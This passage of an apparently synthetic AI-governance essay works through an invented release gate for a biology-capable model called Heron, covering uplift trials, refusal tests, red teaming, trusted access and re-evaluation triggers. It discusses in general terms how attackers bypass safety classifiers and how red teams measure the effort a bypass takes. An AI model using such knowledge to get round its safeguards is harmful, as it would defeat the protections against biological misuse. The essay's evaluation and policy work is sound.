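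OpenAI and Anthropic both waited in 2026 when no law required it, which is also evidence against a simple division between strong public gates and weak private ones. The incentive to release first is a better reason for a common gate than the number of cases on each side. That incentive would be strongest for a developer whose product was ageing, whose new model had been flagged for biological misuse, and whose rival was already selling something similar without safeguards. Neither company was in that position when it chose to wait.

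## A gate for a model flagged for biological misuse, worked through

Suppose that a developer is in that position. Its current product is ageing, a rival already sells something similar, and its new model, Heron, does well on biology tests. Heron and its results are invented, but most of the methods below come from real companies, trials and proposals. The developer keeps Heron's weights on its own servers and wants to offer the model through a public app, to software companies and to biologists. The gate has six steps:

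1. An early-warning score starts the process.
2. The developer fixes the tests and the pass criteria.
3. Testers measure what a helpful-only version can do.
4. Testers try to break the safeguards on the final product.
5. An independent body decides.
6. Certain events, named in advance, reopen the decision.

### The early warning

A developer needs time to prepare safeguards, so it has to learn that a model is dangerous before the model is finished. Google DeepMind therefore tests its models regularly for signs that they are approaching a capability threshold it calls a "critical capability level". Each of these early-warning tests has an alert threshold. In biology, a model reaches the critical level when it could help a poorly resourced attacker enough to substantially increase the attacker's ability to cause mass casualties.

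Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the company ran its full set of tests because Deep Think differed so much from earlier models. The company concluded that the model knew enough about some stages of some attacks to reach the alert threshold, but the company needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level. It released Deep Think anyway, with added safeguards and an internal safety case.

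This was a reasonable way to handle an unclear result if the safeguards worked. Outsiders could not judge whether they did, because the company kept the safety case internal and withheld the details of the attacks it had considered. A model can also reach the alert threshold without reaching the critical level, as Google DeepMind later concluded about Gemini 3 Pro.

The faster models improve between tests, the earlier an alert must come. Suppose Heron's developer considers a score of 80 on its biology questions dangerous, and none of its models has gained more than 12 points between tests. An alert at 68 will go off before a model reaches 80, unless the model improves faster than any before it. Heron scores 71 halfway through training, which starts the gate. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added a set of lower levels in April 2026, called tracked capability levels, for significant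 risks that might appear before a model reaches a critical capability level.

### Fixing the tests and criteria

Heron's developer now writes down which tests it will run and which results will count as a pass, and gives this plan to the body that will decide. It can use *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests. Its 28 items fall into six groups, covering the danger a test concerns, how testers built and scored it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model did, how people did on the same test, and what the developer concluded.

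Two of the checklist's items are especially useful for a gate. A developer should say which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and which results would have proved its overall conclusion wrong. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that none stated concretely what would have proved its conclusion wrong. All three reports came out before the checklist and were among the most detailed of their time.

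The plan also has to name the version of each test, because even small differences between versions can change the result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a set of virology questions when they had to pick one right answer. SecureBio later gave both models a harder version in which they had to find every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A developer that relied on the easier version would have seen no progress.

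The checklist covers only automated tests and question sets, so it doesn't apply to uplift trials or red teaming. It is also a reporting standard, so a developer could meet it by describing a poor test in full. Heron's developer therefore has to set its own pass criteria.

| Test | Version tested | Pass criterion | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Helpful-only | Heron scores below the average expert | Abilities that the questions miss |
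| Expert red teaming | Helpful-only | No expert rates Heron's help as equal to a specialist's | Whether other experts would agree |
| Uplift trial | Helpful-only | The 95% interval for uplift lies entirely below 2 | Help to more skilled people, or from better software |
| Prepared requests | Final product | No dangerous answer to 300 dangerous requests, and no more than 2% of harmless requests blocked | Attacks unlike the ones in the test |
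| Attack on the safeguards | Final product | No general bypass within 200 hours of expert work | What a better or more patient team could do |

Uplift here is a ratio, so 2 means people with Heron succeed twice as often as people without it. The limit of 2 is an assumption for this example. A low score on the question sets is enough for Heron to pass the capability tests, but if it scores as well as the experts, it has to pass both the red teaming and the trial.

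### Question sets and expert opinion

Like Epoch AI, Google DeepMind considers a low score on a question set more informative than a high one, because an attacker needs the kind of knowledge its multiple-choice questions test but also needs other things.

Few leading models still get low scores. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. On one of the six, the experts took a harder version than the model did. The company had compared the model only with its own earlier models, which showed improvement but not how good the model was.

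Refusals can also hide a model's capabilities, as they did with the published gpt-oss. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* combines several tests into one index and finds that some new models score below older ones from the same family because their developers have trained or configured them to refuse more. In describing its methods, SecureBio says it asks developers for a version without filters or safety training as well as one close to the finished product.

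Heron's helpful-only version scores well above the experts, so six specialists spend two weeks trying to get dangerous help from it. They can follow up a promising answer and look for dangers that nobody listed beforehand, which a question set can't do. But they can only estimate how a less skilled person would have done with the same answers. All six rate Heron's help as useful but not as good as a specialist's, so the result now depends on the uplift trial.

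### The laboratory trial of 2025

The 153-person trial that Chan and colleagues mention is the largest public trial of this kind. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited people with no more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers.

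For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory for four hours a day, without guidance, on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. The judges did not know who had used a model. Hong and colleagues had registered completion of three core tasks as their main endpoint in advance.

Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), and five without models did (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models may therefore have had any effect from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

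The researchers pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that a model makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this after the trial had failed to give a clear answer, so the estimate is weaker evidence than a planned result would be. But other findings also suggest that models help. A larger share of the people with models completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without models.

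The models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little. Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with models came to think less of the models as the weeks went by.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that laboratory work depends on skills nobody can learn from text, which many people took the result to prove. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans read the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. For one task, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of them had gone on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 people succeeded. The success rate at the practical stage may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead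 of 21% (12 of 56).

Bad advice from the models explains part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. A new trial could therefore find more uplift. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case, since newer software and more practised users could do better. But they gave participants an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, so the trial measured only how much the models helped with the laboratory work.

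### Two rules for the same interval

Heron's developer can't reuse that trial, because Heron is a newer model. Suppose the developer runs a similar trial and gets the same pooled estimate, 1.4 with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The limit of 2 lies inside the interval, so the two rules give different results. The rule "hold unless shown below 2" blocks Heron's release, because the true uplift could be as high as 2.62. The rule "release unless shown above 2" allows it, because the true uplift could also be 1.4 or less. As in the invented trial with 40 people, the rules differ only in who bears the burden of proof.

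A decision-maker could also ask how likely the uplift is to exceed 2. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published figures well, the chance is about 13%. The strict rule releases a model only when that chance is below 2.5%, and the permissive rule holds a model only when the chance is above 97.5%. A gate could use any threshold in between, such as 10%, as long as somebody chooses it before the trial. For a harm as large as an epidemic, a threshold near 2.5% is easier to defend, and Heron's criterion follows the strict rule.

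The developer also has to specify whether the limit applies to a single task or to the whole project. Suppose an attacker must complete three difficult tasks and a model doubles the chance of success at each. If the tasks are independent, the chance of completing all three rises eightfold, so a limit of 2 for each task would be far too loose. In practice, the tasks are not independent, since the same careful people tend to do well at all of them. In the 2025 trial, the estimated uplift for the three core tasks together was only 1.3. A developer that sets a limit for a single task should still check what it implies for the whole project.

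### The price of a clearer answer

A larger trial would narrow the interval, but the numbers grow quickly when few people succeed. Suppose that 5% of novices succeed without a model and 10% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 435 people in each group. The formula is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² ÷ 0.05²

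Here 0.075 is the average of the two success rates, the final 0.05 is the difference between them, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and an 80% chance of detection. The two groups total 870 people, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had. If each person attended 39 four-hour sessions, as in the 2025 trial, together they would spend about 136,000 hours in the laboratory.

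The strict rule requires an even larger trial, because the developer has to rule out a doubling. If Heron makes no difference and 5% succeed in both groups, the trial needs roughly 620 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that uplift is below 2. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% would require about 2,200 in each group.

Some changes make a trial cheaper. Testers can record how far each person gets instead of only who finishes, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps. They can also choose tasks that more novices complete. A trial needs fewer than 200 people in each group to detect a difference as large as the one in the cell-growing task, which 55% of one group and 69% of the other completed. But an easier task is a poorer substitute for the difficult work that stops most would-be attackers.

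Heron's developer accepts that the model has failed the criterion, treats it as flagged and moves on to the safeguards, rather than paying for a larger trial to be certain. This is a sensible use of money if the safeguards hold, and the developer can still run the trial later.

### Testing the safeguards

The capability tests showed only that Heron might be dangerous without safeguards. Testers next examine the version that users will get, with its trained refusals, classifiers and account checks all running.

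They begin with prepared requests, and can use the public set in *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). Of its 542 requests, a model should refuse 249 from almost everyone, because the answers could help cause a catastrophe. It should answer another 149 only for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some sound alarming, and a model should answer them for anyone. Testing for both wrongful answers and wrongful refusals stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse all biology requests.

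Heron's testers write 300 new dangerous requests, so that the developer can't have trained on them, and Heron answers none. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of it refusing all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a test without failures is 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 attempts without a failure.

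This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that real requests resemble the test requests. An attacker breaks both assumptions. Even if the attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them at a failure rate of 1% would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Attackers also learn from each refusal, so their later attempts are better. Once one person finds a technique that works, others can copy it and succeed nearly every time.

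The 300 requests may also provide less information than 300 independent tests would. If the testers used ten techniques for disguising a request and wrote 30 requests with each, they tested only ten techniques. If none of the ten works, that shows only that fewer than about 26% of techniques work, and even that assumes the ten are a random sample of everything an attacker might try.

So a second team attacks Heron freely, changing its approach as it learns. Such a team can't produce a failure rate, because no one knows how its methods compare with those of future attackers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, measuring how well safeguards resist new kinds of attack is an open area of research (*Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations*, 2025). The team can instead report how much work a bypass took. It finds one after 60 hours, well short of the required 200,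 so Heron fails.

### A common standard for safeguards

Two developers could run these tests so differently that nobody could compare the results. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, makes seven recommendations to change this:

1. Report how safeguards do on shared tests, for each kind of biological risk, and how often they block harmless requests.
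2. Report in a standard way how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and what the model can do afterwards.
3. Assess the safeguards for each main way of offering the model.
4. Say in advance how the safeguards must become stronger as uplift rises, even between two thresholds.
5. Report how new findings change the assessment.
6. Offer vetted researchers trusted access as models become more useful to science.
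7. Add other forms of oversight where that access loosens the model's restrictions.

The third recommendation would have mattered at Anthropic, where the classifiers ran for ordinary users but not for contractors. For Heron, it means separate tests of the public app, the service for software companies, the biologists' version and any copy that staff or contractors use, because a single pass for all of them would hide the one with the weakest safeguards.

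The fourth deals with a gap in the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. They place a model that has just crossed a threshold at the same level as one that is about to reach the next, though the two can have very different abilities. Heron's developer could require 200 hours of resistance at an estimated uplift of 1.4 and 500 hours at an uplift of 3.

GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine the results into one judgment about which attackers a product can withstand. That would give a decision-maker something closer to a pass criterion. But GovAI calls its framework preliminary and notes that current tests mostly cover the model and neglect account checks and monitoring after release. The recommendations have not been formally peer reviewed.

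No standard for a single model can stop someone from combining answers from several. Marshall and colleagues warn that an attacker can take each part of a problem to whichever model is least strict about it. Even if Heron's safeguards work perfectly, the attacker may still get most of what they wanted, which is a reason for all developers to refuse the same things.

### Four possible decisions

The developer sends all its results, including the failed ones, to the body that decides. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) calls a version of this "release gate regulation". A regulator would authorize a model based on independent tests. If the results did not show that the model was safe enough, the regulator could require more tests, safeguards or training.

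For a flagged biological model, there are four sensible outcomes.

| Decision | When it applies | Who can use the dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| General release | The capability tests rule out uplift above the limit | Everyone, because the abilities fall short of the threshold |
| Release with classifiers | The tests don't rule it out, but the public version's safeguards pass | Nobody, unless they get past the safeguards |
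| Trusted access only | The public safeguards fail, but the checks on vetted users pass | Vetted users |
| Hold | The checks on vetted users fail too, or the weights are not secure | No outsider |

Heron can't have a general release, because its trial did not rule out a doubling. It can't yet go to the public with classifiers either, because of the bypass. The checks on vetted users pass, so the decision is trusted access only. The developer spends three weeks fixing the bypass. A new team then attacks the repaired version for 200 hours without finding a general bypass, and Heron goes on public sale with classifiers.

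The new team is important because the same people trying the same methods again would learn only that the developer had blocked those methods. The decision-maker should also see how many rounds Heron needed, because a model that passes on its sixth attempt may have passed by luck.

All four decisions assume that nobody steals the weights. RAND has a five-level scale for protection against theft, and Google DeepMind said its security for Deep Think matched the second level, the level its own policy required.

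The risk of theft is one argument for the two gates that *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes. A developer of one of the largest models would need approval before a large training run and again before release. At the first gate, Heron's developer would have had to show that it could protect the weights and had a plan for testing the model. Nobody would yet know what Heron could do, so officials would have to rely on forecasts and on the size of the run.

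The proposal names five difficulties, and Heron's case shows how far a developer and a regulator can deal with each. An early-warning score filters out models that are plainly safe, which also reduces the regulator's workload. A written plan defines "ready for release". Reliable experiments remain a problem, as the wide interval in the laboratory trial shows. The tests would not stop a developer from releasing Heron without approval, so the law would need penalties large enough to make that unprofitable.

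### What reopens the decision

Heron's approval lists the events that end it or send the model back to an earlier step:

- an update, a new tool or a new way of offering Heron that could change a test result, compared with the version the testers last examined
- a bypass that works on many kinds of dangerous request
- the discovery that a safeguard was not running for some users
- credible evidence that somebody has misused Heron for biological work
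- a new trial or a better test method that suggests higher uplift
- the passing of six months

Each event needs a default response, or the developer will keep selling Heron while people argue about what to do, as airlines kept flying the 737 MAX after its first crash. If someone publishes a general bypass for Heron, public users lose access to advanced biology after 72 hours unless the developer has shown that it has fixed the fault, while vetted users keep their access.

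The expiry date accounts for changes outside the developer's control. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025, and within about a year newer models had stopped making some of the errors that had held novices back. A six-month limit makes the developer check whether its evidence still holds. The check can also help the developer, because a larger trial might show that uplift is below 2 after all, and Heron could then have a general release.

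### How long it would take

A full gate can be slow, mainly because of the uplift trial. The 2025 trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. If Heron's developer started such a trial only after training finished, a rival could release one or two new models before the results were ready.

The main remedy is to act on the early warning. Heron set off its alert halfway through training, so the developer could start the trial on that version and finish before the final version was ready. The final version will probably be stronger, so a good result can't clear it, but a bad result would apply to both versions and give the developer months to prepare safeguards.

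Failing the capability tests also takes less time than passing them, because a developer that accepts Heron may be dangerous needs only the safeguard tests, which take weeks. In this example, repairing the safeguards and having the attack team test them again delays the public version by about two months, but vetted biologists can use Heron from the start. A developer in a hurry could block nearly all of biology at first, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, though the attack team would still have to test the block.

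If every developer skips the large trial and relies on safeguards, nobody will find out how dangerous the models are. Developers could share the cost of a trial, and the 2025 trial already included models from three companies. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, whose representative advised on the design but had no authority over it. A joint trial can't show which company's model helped most unless it has a separate group for each model, and each extra group adds hundreds of participants.

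### What it costs medical research

Because biology is dual use, Heron's classifier will also block some harmless research. Suppose Heron gets a million biology requests a day and ten of them are dangerous. A classifier that catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones will stop nearly all ten, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one in a thousand blocked requests is dangerous. The criterion for Heron allows twice as many false blocks, and a developer that wanted to be very sure of catching all ten would probably have to accept more.

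Trusted access reduces the damage, because professional biologists are the people most likely to trigger the classifier by accident. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that developers otherwise face a crude choice between stifling useful work and allowing misuse. Access controls are not a complete solution, since a vetted person can also turn to weapons work, and the paper itself calls its framework a first step. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now run trusted-access programmes, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

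SecureBio would make the distinction a national rule in the United States, so that unverified users could not use advanced biological abilities by default. With common rules, a laboratory would not have to apply to each company separately, and it would be easier to see who is left out. A large university can prove its credentials quickly, but a small clinic in a poor country or a student between posts may have no one to vouch for them. A fair gate would answer such people by a set deadline, explain any refusal and let them appeal. It would also publish how many harmless requests Heron blocks, as GovAI recommends, so that researchers can object if the number is too high.

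### Who would run the tests

Heron's gate needs specialists to question the model, a team to attack the safeguards and an outside body that can understand the work of both. Few organizations have such people. SecureBio adds that evaluators' access varies by developer, that companies often decide what an evaluator may test, and that nothing obliges companies to act on the findings.

Its remedies include financial incentives. The US government would require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses. Developers that submit their models early and fix the problems testers find would get some protection from lawsuits. This would create the steady demand for evaluators that their small profession needs in order to grow. But the legal protection would have to be narrow. If a company could escape liability for a disaster just because its model had passed a test, it would lose one of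 its main reasons to look for dangers the test missed.

SecureBio also wants standard tests, which would let new evaluators start work without designing their own and make scores comparable between models. Virginia is studying a related scheme in which developers could voluntarily submit models for expert organizations to check, and models that pass would get a seal of approval.

Britain has gone further with public money, setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up medical research with AI and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Its budget could pay for trials much larger than the one in 2025, but up to two thirds of it would come from companies whose models the lab might have to judge. This need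 not rule the lab out as an evaluator, since drug companies also pay fees towards the FDA's reviews, but a company should not be able to withdraw its share after a bad result.

Until there are more evaluators, a regulator could reserve the full gate for models that set off an early warning and accept lighter checks for the rest. It could also delay Heron's public release until a qualified team is free to attack the safeguards, and let vetted biologists use the model in the meantime. That would give the developer a reason to help pay for more testers, ideally through a common fund so that it can't choose who tests its own model.
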